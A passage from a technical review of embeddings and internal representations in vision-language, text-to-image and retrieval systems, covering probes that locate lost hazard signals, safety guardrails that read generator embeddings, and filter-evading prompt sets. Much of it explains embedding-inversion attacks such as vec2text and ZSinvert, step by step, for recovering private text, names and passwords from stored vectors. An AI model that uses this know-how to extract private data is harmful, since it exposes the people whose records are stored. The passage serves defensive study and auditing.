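A low reconstruction error shows that the information survived the connector, but a high one may only mean that f failed to recover it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and two of their results suggest that it happened. When they tried different reconstruction networks on the same LLaVA features, the average loss on VizWiz was 0.050 for a simple three-layer network and 0.237 for a larger transformer. The connector was the same, so the difference came entirely from the reconstruction network. The figures for Idefics2 and Qwen come from transformers, which makes them hard to compare with LLaVA's.

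Qwen's reconstruction error was 1.069. The researchers normalised the vectors before training, so if the reported error is an average per number, always guessing the mean would score about 1. The reconstruction network for Qwen may therefore have learned almost nothing, even though the researchers could find the right bird more than twice as often with the same projected vectors as with the originals.

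A language model also needs particular facts rather than a reconstruction of the encoder's vectors, and probes can test for those facts directly. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found that diagram features a linear probe could read in the image encoder were still readable at the language model's image positions, although some did not reach the final layer. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), however, probes recovered the positions of data points with 100% accuracy from the encoders of three models, but never did as well in the language models' layers. The paper suggests that the language model has to do extra, nonlinear work to get coordinates that were linearly available one step earlier, which would mean the information became less usable but was not necessarily lost.

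Even when a visual detail reaches the language model, the model may not use it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied three models on twelve benchmarks. They could decode the visual evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the last few layers. Many answers also stayed the same, and were still marked correct, as the researchers increasingly blurred the image. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the connector dropped a visual detail.

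### Where a hazard goes after the connector

The same distinction matters for safety. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* uses 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in one version. Neither the image nor the request ("Can I cross now?") is dangerous by itself. The researchers asked three chat models whether each combination of image and request was safe, and separately asked a plain question about the edited detail.

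The models judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they answered the plain question correctly, so the relevant detail had passed through the connector and the language model could report it.

Activation patching from the safe run into the unsafe one showed how the verdict normally forms. In early layers, the difference between the runs was in the image tokens for the edited region. Patching them gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57 (1 means the "safe" verdict returned completely), compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of random image tokens. In middle layers, the difference was in the text after the image. That text is identical in both runs, so its states can differ only because they have taken in information from the image. At 54% to 70% of the model's depth, the difference reached the last input token, which determines the answer.

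When a model perceived a hazard but missed the danger, the states at the edited image region had moved as far in the hazardous direction as in correctly judged cases. The states at the text after the image had moved only 9% to 20% as far, compared with 75% to 85% when the user asked the plain question about the same picture. The hazard information was therefore lost between the image tokens and the text, well after the connector, and the loss depended on what the user asked. Strengthening attention from the text to the most hazard-related image tokens corrected 32 of 59 such cases.

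A probe's usefulness depends heavily on its location. At the last input token, a linear probe mostly reproduced the model's own verdict, including its mistakes, and at the final layer it distinguished safe from unsafe about as well as the model's own score did, so it would have added little to reading the answer. A monitor at the image tokens might do better, but it would also need access to the request, because a red light, for example, is a hazard only to someone who wants to cross.

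Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, studied more openly harmful inputs. In a two-dimensional plot of MiniGPT-v2's last-token states, harmful and benign inputs were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15 and mixed again near the output. They conclude that the model's later layers fail to express a distinction present in its middle layers. The model rarely acted on this distinction in one test set, where it complied with nearly 99% of the unsafe requests.

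But their own probes could still detect the distinction at the end. A linear probe on MiniGPT-v2's output scores identified 98.7% of the harmful inputs in that set and 86.8% in a second one. A classifier can easily find a difference that isn't visible in a flat plot. The scores were also high partly because the benign examples came from ordinary question-answering sets and looked quite unlike the harmful ones. When the researchers used harmful and benign inputs of similar form from the second set, with only ten training examples, the probe's accuracy for MiniGPT-v2 was 70.9%.

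Other evidence also points weakly to the middle layers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 21.7% of attacks succeeded when a defence was applied to layers 16 to 24 of LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 26.8% for early layers and 23.8% for late ones. The task also affects a model's states. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the states for a harmful picture looked more like those for harmless inputs when the model had to locate something in the picture than when it had to answer a question. A threshold set on one kind of request could therefore miss the same picture in another.

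### Reading the embedding that the generator will use

In a text-to-image system, the text encoder's output has to describe the whole request. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open system, pads or cuts every prompt to 77 tokens and outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. The generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using attention to draw information from those vectors. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

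In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) use the encoder's output to check whether a prompt is safe, whereas a conventional filter uses its own model, which may interpret the words differently from the generator. They noticed that the end-of-text token, a marker placed after the last word, attends to all the words of the prompt in every layer, so its vector summarizes the prompt. A three-layer network converts this vector of 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 go to the generator unchanged. For the rest, the system searches for a subset of the prompt's words that is safe but keeps as much of the meaning as possible.

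The researchers trained SafeGuider's classifier on about 80% of a collection of 9,275 ordinary image captions and 10,585 prompts designed to get unsafe images past filters. They then tested it on nine sets of unsafe prompts, most of them from other sources, and it missed at most 5.48% of the prompts in any set. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of ordinary captions from the training source and 0.15% of captions from COCO. A widely used open text filter missed 25% of the prompts in the set where SafeGuider missed 5.48%, and it blocked about 35% of the COCO captions.

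The low false-alarm rates were measured on captions such as "There is a woman walking the sidewalk", which are easy to tell from prompts written to evade a filter. They are weak evidence of how often the classifier would wrongly flag a medical illustrator's request for a picture of a wound. The classifier may also have learned differences in style between the captions and the prompts.

The method also worked on other generators. It missed 5.37% of the prompts in the same difficult set on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% on Flux.1. Flux.1 uses two text encoders, and Qi and colleagues had to retrain the classifier for the second one because it gives the same sentence entirely different coordinates.

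SafeGuider reads only one of the 77 vectors, while the generator can attend to all of them, so the argument that the filter reads exactly what the generator receives is only partly true of this design. Averaging the vectors, as some other systems do, covers every position but can dilute a single important word.

A request can also lose details when it is passed to an image or video generator. *What Semantics Survive the Connector?* (2026) probed systems in which a vision-language model passes editing instructions through a connector to a video generator. After the connector, the probes could still read the type of attribute to be edited almost perfectly, but in one system their accuracy at identifying which slot of the scene to edit fell from 0.923 to 0.739. A filter placed before that connector would read details that the generator may not be able to use.

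### Guardrails inside and outside the pipeline

*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compares two complete safety systems. The outer guardrail has a separate text classifier for the prompt and an image classifier for the finished picture. The inner guardrail has three parts:

1. A small classifier reads the average of the text encoder's vectors and grades the prompt for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. It blocks the worst prompts.
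2. For prompts of intermediate risk, the system reduces the parts of the embedding that point towards the risky concept, in the hope of getting a safe picture instead of a refusal.
3. About halfway through generation, a second classifier checks an estimate of the finished picture and can stop the process.

The team tested both on five open generators with 10,000 prompts, including harmless ones written to resemble risky ones. "Safe" in the table means the system blocked the request or produced a safe image. "Disturbed" is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocked or whose image it noticeably changed.

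| Generator | Safe, no guardrail | Safe, outer | Safe, inner | Disturbed, outer | Disturbed, inner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

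The two systems are almost equally safe, except on FLUX.2. The inner guardrail interferes with far fewer harmless requests, but this advantage may have little to do with where in the pipeline it reads. The outer system refuses everything above a fixed level of risk, while the inner one has thresholds tuned for each generator and can modify a request instead of refusing it. The paper notes that it compares whole systems, not classifiers at matched thresholds.

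Comparing only the prompt classifiers is more informative. The one that uses the generator's embeddings wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, depending on the generator, compared with 8.0% for the better of two outer classifiers. It was also slightly more accurate in grading each kind of risk. However, the generators' text encoders are mostly language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while the outer classifier has 0.28 billion. A separate language model as large as those encoders might do equally well. The clearest advantage of using the embeddings is that it takes less additional computation, because the generator has to run its encoder anyway.

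Both classifiers did much worse at predicting whether the picture itself would be unsafe. The embedding reader flagged 95% to 99% of the requests that led to an unsafe image, but it also flagged 35% to 47% of those whose image turned out safe. The outer classifier's figures were almost the same (35% to 47%), so reading the generator's own embeddings barely helped. Many of the flagged prompts that led to safe images did ask for something risky, but the generator did not produce it. Prompts that named Elsa, one of the protected characters, produced a recognisable Elsa between 22% and 67% of the time, depending on the generator. The text embedding alone cannot show whether the network that uses it can draw her.

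Changing the embedding made the image safe for only 30% to 68% of the flagged prompts that had originally led to unsafe images, so the system still needs a check during generation.

### Signals from the first steps of generation

That check exploits a convenient property of these generators. At time t, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture, the working state x_t is approximately a mixture of the two, and the network predicts the direction v from the noise to the picture. The system can therefore estimate the result early:

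estimated picture = x_t + (1 − t) · v

In *InGuard*, the detector reads this estimate after 44% to 50% of the steps. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was within 1.7 percentage points of that of a classifier run on the finished image. On Z-Image-Turbo, the detector caught 95.6% of risky images and raised false alarms on 9.4% of safe ones, compared with 95.5% and 8.8% for the finished-image classifier. Both false-alarm rates are higher than the 2.6% for the whole inner system, probably because they include safe images that came from risky prompts.

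Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, look even earlier. Many generators compute each step twice from the same noisy state, once with the prompt and once without, and use the difference to push the picture towards the prompt. The researchers subtract the internal activations of the two computations and give a linear classifier the average and typical size of the difference in each channel. The classifier uses steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 to make one decision. Each classifier was trained on 144 plain examples of nudity or violence and 256 safe ones.

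The table compares this method, called CSTI, with six others. The detection rates are averages over nudity and violence prompts, with the range across five generators. They use a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts. The last column shows false alarms for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 on 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones.

| Method | What it reads | Unsafe prompts detected | False alarms on near-miss prompts |
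|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The prompt | 25% | 38.4% |
| Latent Guard | Text embeddings | 40–43% | 16.4%, 14.2% |
| GuardT2I | Text embeddings, converted back to words | 40–42% | 32.5%, 26.1% |
| DAG | Attention during generation | 43–60% | 7.8%, 8.1% |
| Wukong | Early features of the generator | 76–87% | 20.4%, 18.2% |
| IGD | The noise predicted during generation | 76–91% | 15.8%, 16.2% |
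| CSTI | Difference between runs with and without the prompt | 92–96% | 5.3%, 8.3% |

These results strongly favor reading the generation process over reading the export, but the comparison did not include SafeGuider or InGuard's embedding classifier. The choice of threshold also matters. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, GuardT2I caught about 75% of the sexual prompts in the I2P collection, but it also blocked 48% of harmless COCO captions. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught about half of the nudity prompts from I2P. SafeGuider's false-alarm rate was far below 5% in its own tests, so a strict threshold would probably lower its detection rate less, although nobody has reported its results on the near-miss prompts.

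CSTI's success also does not show that the embedding lacked information about the harm. Li, Wu and colleagues count a detection as correct if the prompt was unsafe, regardless of what the picture would have looked like. By step 5, when the picture is still mostly noise, the method detected 88% of nudity prompts and 85% of violent ones. Most likely, the generator's first layers convert information in the embedding into a form that a linear classifier can use.

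InGuard's results are better evidence that some harm depends on the generation itself, because they compare the same prompts with the pictures generated. That may not matter to an operator whose policy forbids certain requests. The embedding contains all the information the generator receives about the request, and checking it takes almost no compute and can be done before image generation starts. An operator who cares about what the user sees has more reason to wait and check during generation. In the tests of CSTI, stopping at step 15 still saved 61% to 72% of the generation time.

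The starting noise should matter as well, since the same embedding can lead to many different pictures. InGuard used a single random seed for every image, so its results do not show how often a prompt produces a harmless picture on one run and a harmful one on the next. A classifier whose only input is the embedding has to give both runs the same label.

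## Stored text embeddings and what can be read back from them

An image generator's text encoder usually outputs one vector per prompt token. In document search, the encoder normally pools its final states into one vector per passage, and many systems scale that vector to length 1. Developers train the encoder to place a question's vector close to the vectors of passages that answer it. GTR-base, an older open encoder used in most of the studies below, outputs vectors of 768 numbers.

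Pipelines store these vectors because a database can compare millions of them quickly. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov et al., 2023) describes an arrangement in which the customer sends only vectors to an outside host, the host returns the number of the best match, and the customer looks up the text on its own machines. This may be less private than it seems. Nobody can read a passage from a list of 768 numbers, but the list has ample room for the exact wording. A 32-token passage holds at most about 480 bits, at 15 bits per token, while 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits at 32 bits each.

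### Guess, re-embed, correct

If e is the stored vector and φ the encoder, an attacker wants the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

There are far too many possible texts to try them all. Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, instead trains two small language models. The first, the inverter, receives e and writes a guess. The second, the corrector, improves the guess in rounds:

1. Embed the current guess with the same encoder.
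2. Give the corrector the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess.
3. Have the corrector write a new version, and return to step 1.

The stronger version of the attack uses beam search, which in each round keeps the several candidates whose vectors are closest to the target.

Suppose a clinic's database holds the vector for "Refund Maria Okafor 80 euros for the cancelled eye test on 3 June". With invented guesses and scores, the attack might go like this:

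| Round | Guess | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | Maria Okoro paid 80 euros for an eye test in June | 0.87 |
| Correction 1 | Refund Maria Okafor 80 euros for the cancelled eye test on 8 June | 0.99 |
| Correction 2 | Refund Maria Okafor 80 euros for the cancelled eye test on 3 June | 1.00 |

The last step matters because a similarity of 0.99 does not guarantee that the details are right. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the second guess at a sentence about a German painter scored 0.99 but got the birthday and town wrong. A score of 1.00 is close to proof that the guess matches the original text, since different texts very rarely have the same vector.

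For 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, the inverter's first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and adding beam search raised this to 92.0%. Most of the improvement comes from re-embedding each guess and comparing the result with the target embedding. In a separate test, a corrector without this step recovered only 4.2% after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal one. Starting from random tokens instead of the inverter's guess made almost no difference.

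Longer passages are much harder to recover exactly. With text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial encoder from OpenAI, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. But exact recovery can understate the loss of privacy. Morris and colleagues tried to reconstruct the first 32 tokens of hospital notes from their embeddings, using notes into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. They recovered 26% of these excerpts exactly, but 89% of the full names.

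### Later tests of the same attack

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the main experiment and recovered 94.0% of the 32-token passages. They used the inverter and corrector that Morris and colleagues had released, so the result confirms the original measurement but doesn't show that the training can be reproduced. On texts unlike the training data, their results were often lower than those originally reported.

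They also found that the attack is sensitive to length. The model for 32-token OpenAI embeddings was not public, so they used one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 60.9% in the original result. On passages of about 81 tokens, it matched the original result.

Passwords were harder to recover because they have little meaning for an encoder to preserve. The OpenAI version recovered 36% of weak passwords such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of strong ones, while the GTR version recovered none.

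In the newest test, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained new inverters and correctors for two more recent commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They attacked 800 texts in each of five categories. The table shows the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

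| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These figures are well below 92%, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. Both commercial encoders leaked more than GTR-base in every category. Elaasar and Lopes also ran a weaker attack, which made at most five corrections and didn't use beam search, a step that had more than doubled exact recovery in 2023. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than many of the training passages, and this difference in length may have hurt the attack, as it did for Seputis and Langerak.

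The health result also needs caution because the texts were questions and requests containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", rather than patient records. Many such questions follow a familiar pattern, so the attacker has less to work out. The experiment used one attack and one training run per encoder, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. In the table, a reconstruction counts as a failure whether it gets only the patient's name wrong or only the name right.

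### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2text needs a new inverter and corrector for every encoder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, avoid this with their method, ZSinvert. An ordinary language model writes candidate texts one token at a time. At each step it proposes 30 likely next tokens for each of up to 30 partial texts, and the attacker keeps the 30 extended texts whose vectors are closest to the target vector. The first pass starts from the prompt "tell me a story", and later passes ask for sentences similar to the best one so far. A correction model then combines several attempts into one guess at the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained this model on attempts for 400 passages from a single encoder, and it improved the results for three other encoders too.

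The reconstructions are rougher than vec2text's. On 32-token web passages, they scored between 50 and 60 on token F1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 100. On Enron emails, GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original, depending on the encoder. This is a low bar, because any leaked information counted. Still, a garbled sentence that names the county in a property deal could give an intruder useful information.

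ZSinvert must still query the encoder, so the attacker has to know which one the victim uses. Search results can reveal this. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified the encoder from a list of candidates by sending odd queries, such as random strings, and comparing the returned documents with those each candidate would return. They needed a copy of the documents, which they assumed to be public, but not the vectors or the order of the results.

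Other attacks need fewer examples. *ALGEN* (2025) reports success with a few leaked samples, whereas earlier methods trained on 100,000 to several million. This matters less when the encoder is a public service, because an attacker can then generate the examples. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million passages cost about $35 at 2023 prices. In Raelijohn and colleagues' comparison, every attack needed either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Keeping the encoder private therefore helps only as long as no such pairs leak.

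### Vectors that outlive their documents

Deleting a record from a vector database may leave its vector on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the vector database ChromaDB through its normal interface. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file. FAISS, a widely used search library, had no working delete function for the type of index they tested.

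They ran vec2text on deleted vectors from 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people and recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these might have been lucky guesses, so they also selected 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. The attack recovered at least one name or place from 9 of them. On real intensive-care notes it recovered almost nothing, whereas Morris and colleagues had recovered 89% of names. The notes in the later test were full of doctors' shorthand, and Morris and colleagues had cut theirs to the length their model was trained on.

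Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. This works only if the key is gone, but the database that held the keys in their test also left deleted data on the disk.

### Page images with a thousand vectors

Some newer search systems embed an image of each page and store a vector for every small patch, about a thousand per page. This gives an attacker much more information. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors, then used it to reconstruct 2,000 pages outside the training data from their vectors alone. Text-recognition software found 47% of the original words in the reconstructed pages.

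Some of those words would appear on any page of the same kind. When Liu and colleagues answered with the most similar page from the training data instead, they got 23% of the words. The gap was larger for numbers, acronyms and capitalised words, where the redrawn pages recovered 45% and the most similar training pages 15%. When they used a redrawn page as a search query, the system ranked the true source first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. This test measures how faithful the redrawn page is. It isn't an attack in itself, because someone who already has a document can embed it and search the index directly.

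Two protections each reduced word recovery to about 8%, below the result from the most similar training page. The first shuffles the order of the vectors, which does not affect search. But each vector still carries traces of its position on the page, and another model used those traces to restore the order. The share of pages whose source ranked first then rose from 3.8% to 93.5%, although word recovery reached only 23%. The second protection merges similar vectors and kept 98% to 99% of search quality. Liu and colleagues could not invert the merged vectors, but they did not try to recover positions from them as they had for the shuffled ones.

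The results also depend heavily on the encoder. With a second search model, the redrawn pages retrieved their source 70.2% of the time but contained only 8% of its words, while the most similar training page contained 22%.

### What noise does to recovery and search

A simple defence for ordinary text embeddings is to add a small random number to every entry of the vector. The table combines GTR-base results from Morris and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues. NDCG@10 measures search quality from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences two texts share. The last two columns use different measures, so only the changes within each column are comparable.

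| Standard deviation of the noise | Search quality | Vec2text (BLEU) | ZSinvert (token F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

Adding noise of scale 0.01 to each entry of an embedding nearly stops vec2text from recovering the text and lowers search quality by only 2%. Noise of scale 0.1 destroys search, because across 768 entries it adds up to a displacement of about 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8, nearly three times the length of a vector scaled to 1.

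ZSinvert's results barely change at a noise level of 0.01. The method is designed to recover the text's general meaning, which the noise must preserve for search to work. The vec2text figures also come from models trained on clean vectors, and an attacker who prepares for the noise can recover more of the text than those figures show.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, consider an attacker who can obtain only noisy vectors, even for texts the attacker chooses. Vec2text then compares a noisy target with a noisy guess, and the difference between them has twice the noise variance of either vector. As the guess gets closer to the original text, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector starts responding to the noise.

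Their solution is to clean both vectors first. Normally, engineers would train a denoiser h by comparing its output with the clean vector, but this attacker has no clean vectors. Wang and colleagues instead use a classical result, Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a noisy vector y with d entries and noise of standard deviation σ, they minimise

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

The first term keeps the output near the observed vector. The second penalises a denoiser whose output follows every small change in its input, since much of that change is noise. On average, the total equals the squared distance between the output and the clean vector. Adding this step to vec2text raised BLEU by about 154% compared with vec2text trained on noisy vectors, and raised shared-word scores by 32% to 60%. The BLEU gain is large in relative terms but starts from a low score, so noise still protects much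 of the exact wording.

Seputis and Langerak tested rounding every entry to one of 256 values, a defence with no noise level to tune. On one dataset, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while search quality stayed at 0.281. On another, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The larger drop is surprising because, in a vector of length 1, this rounding moves an entry by at most about 0.004, and usually by far less, while random noise of 0.001 hardly affected vec2text. Seputis and Langerak acknowledge that an attacker could train on rounded vectors.

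Another option is to transform the vectors before sending them to the host. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports that this cut a measure of word overlap from 77 to about 20 or less in most versions, with a loss of about 1% in search accuracy. The only attack tested was vec2text. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes multiplying all vectors by a secret number as a defence. If the encoder always produces vectors of length 1, an attacker could undo this by scaling them back to length 1.

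### Turning a vector into named concepts

Inversion produces a text, but it doesn't explain why a search engine considers two texts similar. For that, Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned directions. If h is the embedding,

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

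Here z has 32 times as many entries as h, and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero, leaving k active on average. Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. Park and colleagues trained several versions on embeddings that SimLM, an open search encoder, produced from about 8.8 million web passages.

The entries have no names at first. To name one, Park and colleagues collected the passages that activated it most strongly and asked a language model to summarise what they had in common. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest concept was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", followed by weaker ones about income and about fashion in the same period.

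They checked in three ways whether the concepts preserve what was in the vector:

- Reconstruction error is one minus the fraction of variance explained, the score used for natural language autoencoders.
- Search quality is MRR@10, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. Park and colleagues ran the search with ĥ in place of h.
- Ranking order is the rank correlation between the results from h and those from ĥ, where 1 means the same order.

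The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether each concept has a clear meaning. GPT-4.1 mini was given nine passages that strongly activate a concept and one that does not, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Active concepts (k) | Reconstruction error | Search quality | Rank correlation | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
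| Original vector | 0 | 0.411 | 1 | – |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.93 | 86% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.95 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.96 | 76% |

Using more concepts makes the reconstruction more faithful but each concept harder to interpret. With 32 concepts, search quality has fallen by a fifth, but the rank correlation is still 0.93. The correlation understates the loss because it covers a long list and hardly changes when a few results near the top swap places, and those are the results the next component will read.

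People who read the descriptions of a passage's concepts picked the right passage out of ten 94% of the time. They also used the descriptions to predict which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, and were correct in 90% to 94% of cases. However, the nine wrong passages in the first test were random, so knowing the topic was often enough to pick the right one. Last year's electricity invoice and this year's would probably activate nearly the same concepts, so the descriptions might not help an investigator see why the retriever chose the wrong one.

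The named concepts leave out some of the information in a vector. The reconstruction misses between 11% and 19% of the variation in the vectors. Park and colleagues also gave less weight to concepts that appear in many passages, because these tend to be abstract and hard to interpret. An inspector therefore sees less of them, even though they affect the original similarity score. Park and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders generally miss some features and depend on their training data. A concept's name also covers only what its strongest examples share. The passage about the 1960s gave the price of a new house as $12,700, but none of the names of its five strongest concepts included that figure. Vec2text can recover exact names and dates from other encoders' vectors, so a harmless-looking list of concepts is poor evidence that a vector contains nothing private.

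### The same index for an intruder and an auditor

An auditor can inspect an index with the same methods an intruder would use to read its stored vectors. If a company says it has deleted a customer's records, an auditor with the index files can look for leftover vectors and try to invert them. If the documents are missing, inversion may show what kind of material the index holds. Concepts suit a broader survey, such as finding every vector related to medical treatment in an index that should contain only invoices. Park and colleagues did not test their concepts on this kind of task, so an auditor would first have to check that the concepts cover it.

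An auditor who already has the documents has less reason to invert their embeddings, but can still use the stored vectors to check that the index matches the documents. Embedding each document again and comparing the result with the stored vector would expose an entry that someone had altered or added.

Re-embedding also makes inverted text easier to verify than the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, many of whose claims are false. An auditor with a clean vector and the right encoder can embed the recovered text and accept it only if the similarity is practically 1. Noise removes this test, because even the correct text no longer matches exactly. A company that adds noise to the vectors it sends to a host could keep the clean ones for its auditors, but would then have to protect them as carefully as the documents.

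## Retrieved passages and what the ranking leaves out

A stored vector affects an answer only if its passage is among the few, often five, that the retriever hands to the language model. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write retrieval and generation as

R(q, D) = the k documents Dᵢ in D with the highest σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

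y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the query, D is the document collection, E is the encoder, and σ is the similarity measure. F is the language model (also called the generator), P is its instruction, and y is the answer.

The similarity scores appear in the first formula but not in the second. The retriever uses them to choose the passages and then usually discards them, along with the rejected candidates. The prompt also rarely includes evidence of how reliable a source is. If the retriever in the invoice chain returns last year's invoice, the generator receives the same prompt whether this year's invoice ranked a close sixth or was never in the index.

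### Sets of documents that no query can return

Some retrieval failures follow from the geometry of the embeddings. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that if the vectors have too few dimensions, some sets of documents can't be the top results for any query.

The smallest case has three documents, each represented by one number, with a < b < c. The score is the query's number multiplied by the document's. A positive query ranks them c, b, a, and a negative one ranks them a, b, c. Document b always comes second, so no query makes a and c the top two. With a second dimension, the three vectors can point in directions 120 degrees apart, and a query pointing directly away from any one document ranks the other two above it.

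For the general case, make a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, and write +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The sign rank of this table M is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs. If d is the smallest number of dimensions that lets every query rank its relevant documents first, then

sign rank(M) − 1 ≤ d ≤ sign rank(M)

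In the three-document case, the rows are (+,+,−), (+,−,+) and (−,+,+). A rank-1 matrix can't have these signs because its rows are multiples of one another, so the signs of any two rows would either all match or all be opposite. The 120-degree arrangement gives a rank-2 matrix with these signs. The bound therefore allows d to be 1 or 2, and the example on the line rules out 1.

This limit is less restrictive than it sounds. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that, according to older results, if no query has more than k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however large the collection. Five dimensions are therefore enough for every possible pair of documents, and 768 are enough for every set of up to 383. But the known construction separates relevant from irrelevant documents by tiny differences in score,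 which rounding would erase.

Weller and colleagues' revised paper therefore centres on a bound with a safety margin. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and every relevant document must outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof shows that the queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in d dimensions. With γ = 0.1, returning any 100 documents out of a million takes at least 425 dimensions, and returning any 1,000 takes at least 3,296. For any five out of a billion, the formula gives only 42.

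These are minimums, and a real system may need more. But Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to approach the best possible margin. This number grows slowly with the size of the collection, so dimension alone is unlikely to be the main problem for an assistant that reads five passages.

### A simple test that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each question, and the questions cover nearly every pair of people in a group of 46. The table shows each model's recall, the share of correct documents it found, at full size.

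| Model | Type | Recall in top 2 | Recall in top 100 | Top 2, with only the 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | One vector per text | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM 7B | One vector per text | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embed | One vector per text | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embed | One vector per text | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
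| BM25 | Keyword matching | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

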